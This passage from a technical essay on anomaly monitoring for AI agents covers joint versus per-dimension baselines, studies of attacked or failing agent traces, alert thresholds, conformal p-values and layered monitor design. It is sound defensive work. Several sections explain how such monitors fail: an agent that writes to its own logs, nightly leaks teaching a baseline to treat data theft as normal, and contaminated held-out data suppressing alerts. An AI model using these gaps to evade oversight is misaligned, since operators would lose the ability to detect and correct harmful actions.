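|---|---|---|
| Database read and external email | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| Exactly one of them | 89.8% | 49.5% |
| Neither | 10.0% | 30.1% |

On these sessions, the summed surprise has a ROC-AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. The ratio score reaches 0.71. It can't do better because nearly half of the anomalies contain exactly one of the two effects, so those anomalies are identical to ordinary sessions. With more dimensions, anomalies could break more relations, and a joint detector would usually have more evidence to use.

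In ADBench, the best unsupervised detector for dependency anomalies was k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which scores a record by its distance from the kth most similar past record. Second was the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the area around a record is with the areas around its neighbours. Both use all the dimensions together. The per-dimension detectors in the benchmark, HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, all ranked lower.

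On the 57 datasets with their original anomalies, by contrast, no unsupervised detector was statistically better than all the others. Han and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on whether a detector's assumptions match the type of anomaly. For an operator, a detector's average rank across many datasets is therefore a poor guide to whether it will flag an unusual combination of effects.

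KNN, the winning method, may not suit effect records either. Suppose the company used KNN with k = 5 on its two yes/no effects. Its 10,000 past sessions include 18 with both a database read and an external email, so a new session with both has at least five exact copies in the past data. The new session's distance from its fifth-nearest neighbor is therefore zero, the least suspicious score possible. KNN should work better when the record includes quantities or many more effects, because exact copies are then less common.

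In the same benchmark, most detectors that learned from labelled anomalies did worse on dependency anomalies than KNN, which used no labels. Han and colleagues suggest that a limited set of labelled examples can't represent all the forms such anomalies take. That seems plausible for agents too, since one leak might combine a database read with an email and another might combine a credential with a DNS change.

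The researchers also copied each anomaly until it appeared six times, in both the training and test data. The ROC-AUC of the unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16.4%, because they relied on anomalies being rare. An agent that leaks data every night could cause the same problem if nobody removes those sessions from its baseline.

This experiment isolates the value of relations better than the others, because each dimension has the same distribution in the anomalies as in the normal records. But the benchmark doesn't show how common such anomalies are elsewhere. An operator could repeat the test on real effect records, without fitting a copula, by building fake sessions in which each value comes from a different past session. If a joint baseline can't tell the fake sessions from real ones, the agent's effects may have few relations worth learning, or the operator may not have enough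 data to learn them.

### Two studies of agent traces

Two recent studies train detectors on records of what agents did. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) looks for attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacker changes the arguments of the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses, or both.

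The detectors used two kinds of information, metadata and content. The metadata were each tool's name, the length of its response and a number derived from its arguments. The content was embeddings of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes instead of attacks. They ran two systems of cooperating agents, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They reduced each run to 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of tools, the tokens used and the total time. A run counted as anomalous if it left the route experts expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or logged an error.

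The paper reports 4,275 runs for the stock market assistant, but the correct number is probably 4,725, with two digits swapped. The paper's own counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The researchers also combined 525 user prompts with three system prompts and three language models, which gives 4,725 runs. The test set is consistent with the higher number too, since its 438 anomalies are 15% of 2,921.

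With the total settled, the published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out how many test runs each detector flagged:

| Detector | Training data | Anomalous runs caught (of 438) | Normal runs flagged (of 271) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 425 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 412 | 12 |
| Naive Bayes | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 365 | 11 |
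| SVDD | Normal runs | 422 | 9 |
| Isolation forest | Normal runs | 424 | 63 |
| K-means | Unlabelled runs | 418 | 84 |

### Adding features up or combining them

Neither study compares a per-dimension baseline with a joint one. The closest comparison is between logistic regression, which adds a weighted contribution from each feature, and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. In a tree, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

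XGBoost did better than logistic regression in both studies. Using content features, Zavrak found a ROC-AUC of 0.975 for XGBoost and 0.917 for logistic regression. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the scores were 0.758 and 0.743. For the stock market assistant, XGBoost was 98.0% accurate and logistic regression was 94.6% accurate.

Combinations may not explain all of the difference, because trees can also capture patterns in a single feature that ordinary logistic regression cannot. For example, if both very short and very long runs are suspicious, a tree can flag both, while ordinary logistic regression can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with length. Training a version of XGBoost in which each tree uses a single feature would help separate the two advantages, because it could still flag both ends of a range but could not learn combinations. Neither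 study includes this test.

Naive Bayes is the most direct example of treating features separately, and it had the lowest accuracy of the supervised detectors in Pathak and colleagues' study. The version they used also assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, which may describe step counts and running times poorly. And since long runs use more steps, tokens and time, the model may count nearly the same evidence three times. Its low accuracy therefore isn't a clean measure of what combinations contribute.

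The labels in this study also favour detectors that can relate features to each other. Two of the most influential features were the total number of steps and the number of unique steps. Eight steps may be ordinary, and so may five unique steps, but a run with eight steps, only five of them unique, must have repeated something. The researchers defined a cycle by almost the same comparison of total and unique steps, so the detectors probably learned the labelling rule, among other things.

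This is a real relationship anomaly, but detecting it doesn't require a joint baseline. An operator who knows about the relation can subtract unique steps from total steps and record the result as a new dimension, "repeated steps". A per-dimension baseline will then flag an unusual number of repeats. Joint models are more useful for relations that nobody has thought to turn into a dimension.

### Learning only from normal runs

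Support vector data description (SVDD) is the closest of these detectors to a joint baseline. It uses all 16 features together to learn a boundary around the normal runs, and flags any run that falls outside it. For the stock market assistant, SVDD caught 96% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 3.3%. This was almost as good as XGBoost, even though SVDD wasn't trained on any anomalies. The isolation forest, which also learned from normal runs, caught two more anomalies than SVDD but flagged 23% of the normal runs.

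SVDD did much worse for the research and writing assistant. The published scores imply that it caught 84 of 86 anomalies but also flagged 12 of 49 normal runs, or 24%. This may be partly because it had only about 225 normal runs to learn from, compared with about 1,260 for the stock market assistant. The false alarm rate is also quite uncertain because the test included only 49 normal runs.

Pathak and colleagues argue that SVDD is more practical than XGBoost because normal runs are easier to collect than labelled anomalies. That is probably true, though they tuned every detector's settings on a validation set that contained anomalies, so the SVDD results still benefited from labels. They also didn't train a detector such as HBOS on the same normal runs, so we can't tell whether SVDD succeeded because it considered the features together or because most anomalies had at least one extreme value.

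SVDD missed 16 of the stock market assistant's anomalies, including all 13 that XGBoost missed. The researchers found that the missed anomalies tended to be short runs in which the agents took a wrong route without repeating a step or causing an error. These runs had feature values close to those of normal runs.

A leak by the invented company's agent could easily look like this, since it takes only one database read and one email. The 16 features mostly measure how large a run was, not which effects it had. A joint model of run length, tokens and time wouldn't help if the record didn't show that the agent had read the database and sent an email.

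### What else the detectors could use

In Zavrak's strongest result, a neural network had a ROC-AUC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. This isn't surprising, because the attacks mostly changed the tools' inputs or outputs rather than the choice of tools. TraceAegis also performed worst on familiar sequences of calls with the wrong content. Zavrak's result shows that an effect record can omit the evidence a detector needs, but it doesn't show that combinations of effects are uninformative, because the attacks weren't designed to create unusual combinations.

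In one test run, even using content, the network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another makes little difference to the meaning of a call, even if the second file is confidential.

Some of the networks also received a graph of each session, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that shared text. The best of these scored 0.917, compared with 0.896 for a similar network without the graph, and another graph network scored slightly below 0.896. The graph therefore added little, but this was a weak test of order and data flow. The links had no direction, so the networks couldn't use them to distinguish a database read followed by an email from the reverse. The search for shared text also skipped any response longer than 1,000 characters. If an agent read a long list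 of customers and pasted it into an email, the graph would have no data-flow link between the two calls.

The way a researcher splits the data can affect results more than the choice of model. Zavrak first split the sessions at random, so the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and a detector using only metadata scored 0.898. When the test contained only new tasks, its score fell to 0.640. Much of the detector's apparent performance came from recognising tasks, since each task tends to use its own set of tools.

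A company's agent repeats its tasks, so a baseline could realistically have seen normal sessions of the same kind. But the random split provided labelled attacks on every one of those tasks, which a company is much less likely to have.

The silent-failure study may have a similar problem. The stock market assistant ran each of its 525 prompts nine times, and Pathak and colleagues report only the proportions of their data split. If they split individual runs at random, nearly every prompt in the test set would also have appeared in training. The detectors might then score lower on new prompts than in the published results.

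The normal sessions in the tool-call study came from eight language models, but all the attacks in the main dataset targeted only one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could therefore also appear to detect attacks by recognising this model's writing style. Zavrak checked that the metadata couldn't be used to identify the model, but acknowledges that the content might be.

Much of the detectors' performance also came from labelled data. A network trained on 1% of the labelled sessions had a ROC-AUC of 0.584 on the main dataset, not far above chance. With 10% of them it reached 0.800, and with all of them 0.944. Training first on unlabelled normal sessions did not help. The invented company has 10,000 past sessions but no labelled attacks, so it could not train any of these supervised detectors, and their scores are a poor guide to how well its baselines would work.

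## Thresholds, alert volume and combining detectors

A detector's ROC-AUC doesn't show how many alerts someone will have to read, or how many of them will be real. Those numbers depend heavily on how rare harm is.

Suppose a large company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of which does harm. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On an average day it raises:

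true alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alerts: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

About 1.8% of alerts (0.9 of 50.9) are true. Catching every harmful session would raise this share to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 15%. For half of its alerts to be true, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 normal sessions.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, at most 2% of alarms would be real. With a rate of one in 100,000, two thirds would be real if the detector caught every intrusion. The anomaly detection results that Axelsson reviewed all had false alarm rates of at least one in 10,000.

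His intrusion numbers were assumptions, and he counted each intrusion as a single event. An intruder who uses a stolen account for a week, or an agent that leaks data every night, gives the detector many more chances. But the detector may get only one chance to catch an agent that leaks a customer file once.

False alerts also change how people respond to real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. *Detecting Shadow AI* says a false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time and can also interrupt a user who did nothing wrong. At five minutes each, 50 false alerts a day would take over four hours. If the monitor held emails until someone reviewed them, 50 legitimate emails would also be late each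 day.

The invented company runs only 100 sessions a day, so the same monitor would raise one false alert every two days. That workload is manageable, but if harm were equally rare, the reviewer would still read about 55 false alerts for each real one.

Small tests can't show that a false alarm rate is low enough. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared four detectors on security logs that included 24 normal scenarios. One detector flagged none of them, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 12%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 normal sessions without a false alarm.

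### False alarms across many tests

A monitor that runs many tests on each session has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of k tests has a false alarm rate of a and the tests are independent, the share of normal sessions with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With 20 effects and a rate of 0.1% per test, the totals are:

| Tests on each session | Number of tests | Normal sessions flagged | False alerts per 10,000 sessions |
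|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect | 20 | 2.0% | 198 |
| Every pair | 190 | 17.3% | 1,731 |
| Every triple | 1,140 | 68.0% | 6,804 |

Real tests won't be independent, because many pairs share an effect. For example, 19 of the 190 pairs include the database read. If false alarms tend to occur in the same sessions, the pair tests will flag fewer normal sessions in total. In the worst case, no two false alarms occur in the same session, and the pair tests flag 19% of normal sessions.

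The simplest remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. To keep the total false alarm rate across all 190 pairs at or below 0.5%, the monitor could limit each test to a rate of 0.5%/190, or about one false alarm in 38,000 sessions. But the company has only 10,000 past sessions, too few to set such a threshold from data, and with stricter thresholds the monitor would also miss more harmful sessions.

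Another option is to combine the tests into one score, such as the lowest ratio among all the pairs in a session, and use a single threshold for it. The monitor can set this threshold from the combined scores of past sessions, as NIDES did. However, each extra pair gives an ordinary session another chance of a low ratio, so the threshold still has to get stricter as the list of pairs grows.

The company can also test only the pairs with the most serious consequences. Suppose 4 of its 20 effects read sensitive data and 3 others can send data out. Twelve pairs combine one of each, and testing each at 0.1% would flag about 1.2% of normal sessions. This list would miss harmful pairs of other kinds, so the company could log low ratios for the remaining 178 pairs and have someone check a sample each week.

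### Setting a threshold from held-out sessions

A threshold based on the sessions that trained a baseline tends to be too low, because the baseline has already adapted to those sessions. The company could instead train on 8,001 of its past sessions and hold out the other 1,999. The monitor scores the n held-out sessions and calculates a conformal p-value for each new one:

p = (1 + number of held-out sessions at least as unusual)/(n + 1)

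With a threshold of 0.5%, the monitor raises an alert when p is at most 0.5%. If nine held-out sessions are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, and the monitor raises an alert. If there are ten such sessions, p is 0.55% and it does not.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that, with this method, the chance of a false alarm on a normal session is no higher than the threshold if the session comes from the same distribution as the held-out sessions and is independent of them. This holds for any score, including the summed surprise, T² and the ratio score. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unusual sessions, since even a score made of random numbers would meet the same false-alarm limit. The guarantee also no longer applies if the agent's behaviour changes, so a new model version needs new held-out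 sessions.

With n held-out sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.5% needs at least 199 sessions and one of 0.1% needs at least 999. The large company would need about 11,100 to use the threshold at which half of its alerts are true.

These are minimums, and the guarantee holds only on average over the held-out sets an operator might have collected. For scores without ties, Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false alarm rate that a particular set produces. With a threshold of 0.5%, it has these ranges:

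| Held-out sessions | False alarm rate (middle 90% of sets) | False alerts per 10,000 normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.03% to 1.5% | 3 to 149 |
| 1,999 | 0.27% to 0.78% | 27 to 78 |
| 19,999 | 0.42% to 0.58% | 42 to 58 |

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen level of confidence, they are valid for the operator's particular held-out set. With 1,000 held-out sessions and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%. At a threshold of 0.5%, the monitor would then flag only sessions more unusual than all 1,000.

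Yes/no effects produce many tied scores. Suppose the company scores sessions by the joint surprise of the database read and the external email, and 4 of its 1,999 held-out sessions contain both effects. A new session with both has a p-value of 5/2,000, or 0.25%, and raises an alert. The next most unusual kind of session, with neither effect, makes up about 10% of sessions and has a p-value of about 10%. The actual false alarm rate is therefore about 0.2%, not 0.5%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, mention that small random noise can break ties. Here it would raise the rate to 0.5% only by flagging random sessions with neither effect, which would waste the reviewer's time.

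An operator may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the false alarm rate. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate, which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit to a chosen level q. The monitor sorts the p-values of a day's m sessions from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times q/m, and flags that session and all those before it.

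Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average over held-out sets. But harmful sessions are still harder to flag when they are rare. With 10,000 sessions a day and q = 50%, a harmful session must have a p-value of 0.005% or less to be flagged on its own, which requires at least 19,999 held-out sessions.

Other ways of combining sessions can fail because p-values calculated from the same held-out set depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. For example, an operator might check whether a whole month looks unusual with Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three times as many new sessions as held-out ones and both numbers are large, a Fisher's test set to a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%, and they provide a correction.

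### A layered design

The detectors have different blind spots, so it makes sense to combine them. Axelsson notes that researchers proposed combining anomaly detection with signatures as early as 1988. The invented company could use four layers.

Written rules cover a few severe combinations, such as creating an administrator account and deleting an audit log, and include the company's narrow signature for customer data leaks. They work from the first day and can hold an action until someone approves it.

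A per-dimension baseline covers rare effects and extreme quantities, including ones that no rule mentions. The company sets the baseline's threshold from held-out sessions, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

Ratio scores cover pairs of individually common effects that the per-dimension baseline misses. The company calculates them across all tasks, because the ratio for the database read and the external email is 1 within refund sessions alone. It tests only a short list of pairs and uses the 0.02 threshold.

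A pooled baseline for a new task uses frequencies from similar tasks. If the baseline for exchanges uses refund frequencies, where external email has a frequency of 0.2%, an external email in the first exchange session carries 9.0 bits of surprise. Without pooling, a monitor that adds one to each count would assign an external email only 4.5 bits, even after 20 exchanges with no external email.

Each layer gives the reviewer a specific reason for an alert:

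| What the agent does | Layer | Reason shown to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an administrator account and deletes an audit log | Rule | The name of the rule and the two matching tool calls |
| Deletes 400 files | Per-dimension baseline | 400 files deleted; normally none or one |
| Issues a refund without checking the policy | Ratio score | 9 past sessions with this combination; 2,475 expected |
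| Reads three customer rows and emails a stranger | Ratio score | 18 past sessions with this combination; 2,034 expected |
| Sends an external email during the first exchange | Pooled baseline | No past exchanges; 0.2% of refund sessions include this effect |

The alert should also link to the tool calls and show the recipient, so the reviewer can judge whether the session caused harm.

If the short list contains both pairs in the table, the ratio scores would flag at most 27 of the 10,000 past sessions, or 0.27%. Adding the per-dimension baseline raises the maximum to 0.47%, or about one false alert every two days, not counting alerts from the rules and the new task.

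### When the layers disagree

Four of the five sessions in the table trigger only one layer, so an alert from one layer should be enough to prompt a review. Requiring two layers to agree would greatly reduce false alarms, but the company would catch only the session with the administrator account, which also has about 20 bits of summed surprise.

A layer may raise no alert because it has too little evidence, as with the ratio score for the administrator account and the audit log. Similarly, a joint baseline that has learned to treat a routine credential leak as normal should not override a rule that forbids the leak.

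The opposite disagreement occurs when a person's approval exempts an email from a rule, but the ratio score still flags the session. The reviewer should see the approval next to the ratio. If such flags are common, the company can add approval to the effect record and calculate the ratio for unapproved emails only.

When several layers flag the same session, the monitor should send one alert that lists all the reasons. The response should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it, not just on how unusual it is. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting for more evidence might suit a skill that produces slightly odd sessions, but not an agent emailing a customer list, because nobody can recall the list once it is sent.

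### Approving a new combination as normal

Suppose the company adds the delivery emails, which pair a database read with an external email, and a reviewer finds the first alerts harmless. If the monitor adds these sessions to its baseline automatically, about two dozen of them are enough to raise the pair's ratio above 0.02. The ratio score then stops flagging this pair in refund sessions too.

Dismissing an alert and approving a combination should therefore be separate decisions. A reviewer can dismiss an alert after checking one session. For approval, the manager responsible for delivery emails could explain why the work needs the combination, and someone responsible for security could decide whether to accept it.

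The approval should be as narrow as the written rule's exception for delivery emails. The company should keep the approved sessions out of the ratio for other tasks, record who approved the change, and set a date to review it. It should also keep the previous baseline so it can undo a mistake.

The agent should have no say in this decision and no way to edit the baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when human approval is necessary. They also advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, since an agent that can change its logs could change what the monitor learns.

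### Harmful sessions in the training data

An unnoticed leak can affect a baseline the same way an approved change does. If a compromised skill emails customer data to a stranger every night and the monitor learns from every session, the ratio score stops flagging the pair in less than a month. Axelsson warns that an attacker could teach a detector to treat his activities as normal in this way.

The first leaks would raise alerts, so the monitor should keep flagged sessions out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. Excluding flagged sessions doesn't help with harm that was already routine when the company collected its first sessions. Before training, someone should check which combinations are common and whether any match a severe rule.

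Harmful sessions in the held-out data can prevent alerts by raising the p-values of similar new sessions. Suppose ten of the 1,999 held-out sessions are leaks with the same very high score. A new leak with that score has a p-value of at least 11/2,000, or 0.55%, so it raises no alert at a threshold of 0.5%, even if the baseline learned only from normal sessions.

Bashari and colleagues also found, on nine datasets, that harmful cases in the held-out data usually reduced detection instead of causing more false alarms. They proved that this happens when harmful cases tend to score higher than normal ones. If the detector gives harmful sessions low scores, as it might with a routine leak, those sessions can raise the false alarm rate instead.

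Bashari and colleagues recommend having someone label the highest-scoring held-out cases and remove only those that prove harmful. If the company checked the 50 highest-scoring sessions, it would find all ten leaks in the example, but it would miss any leak with an ordinary score. Deleting the most unusual sessions without checking them is a poor alternative because it can remove normal sessions and raise the false alarm rate. If the company removed the top ten and all of them were normal, the rate would rise from 0.5% to about 0.95%.

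### Guidance published in 2026

Official guidance published in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports monitoring in layers. Besides rules and behavioural baselines, they recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs. They also recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does, and comparing its current objectives with an approved specification before it acts. They advise that reviewers prioritise high-risk incidents and that requests to delete logs wait for human approval.

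The Frontier Model Forum advises operators to monitor for anomalous behaviour but not to rely on detection alone while defences against prompt injection are immature. It recommends keeping fixed limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where manipulated text can't override them. The Forum also describes a possible form of oversight in which people step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions. It warns that reviewers who click through requests may create an illusion of oversight, which is a good reason to limit false alerts.

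Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*, the framework explains how organisations should decide what to log and covers alert thresholds and interventions based on risk.

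Neither the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nor the Forum says what false alarm rate is acceptable or whether a baseline should include combinations of effects. An operator could follow both documents using only per-dimension baselines and miss the invented company's leak.
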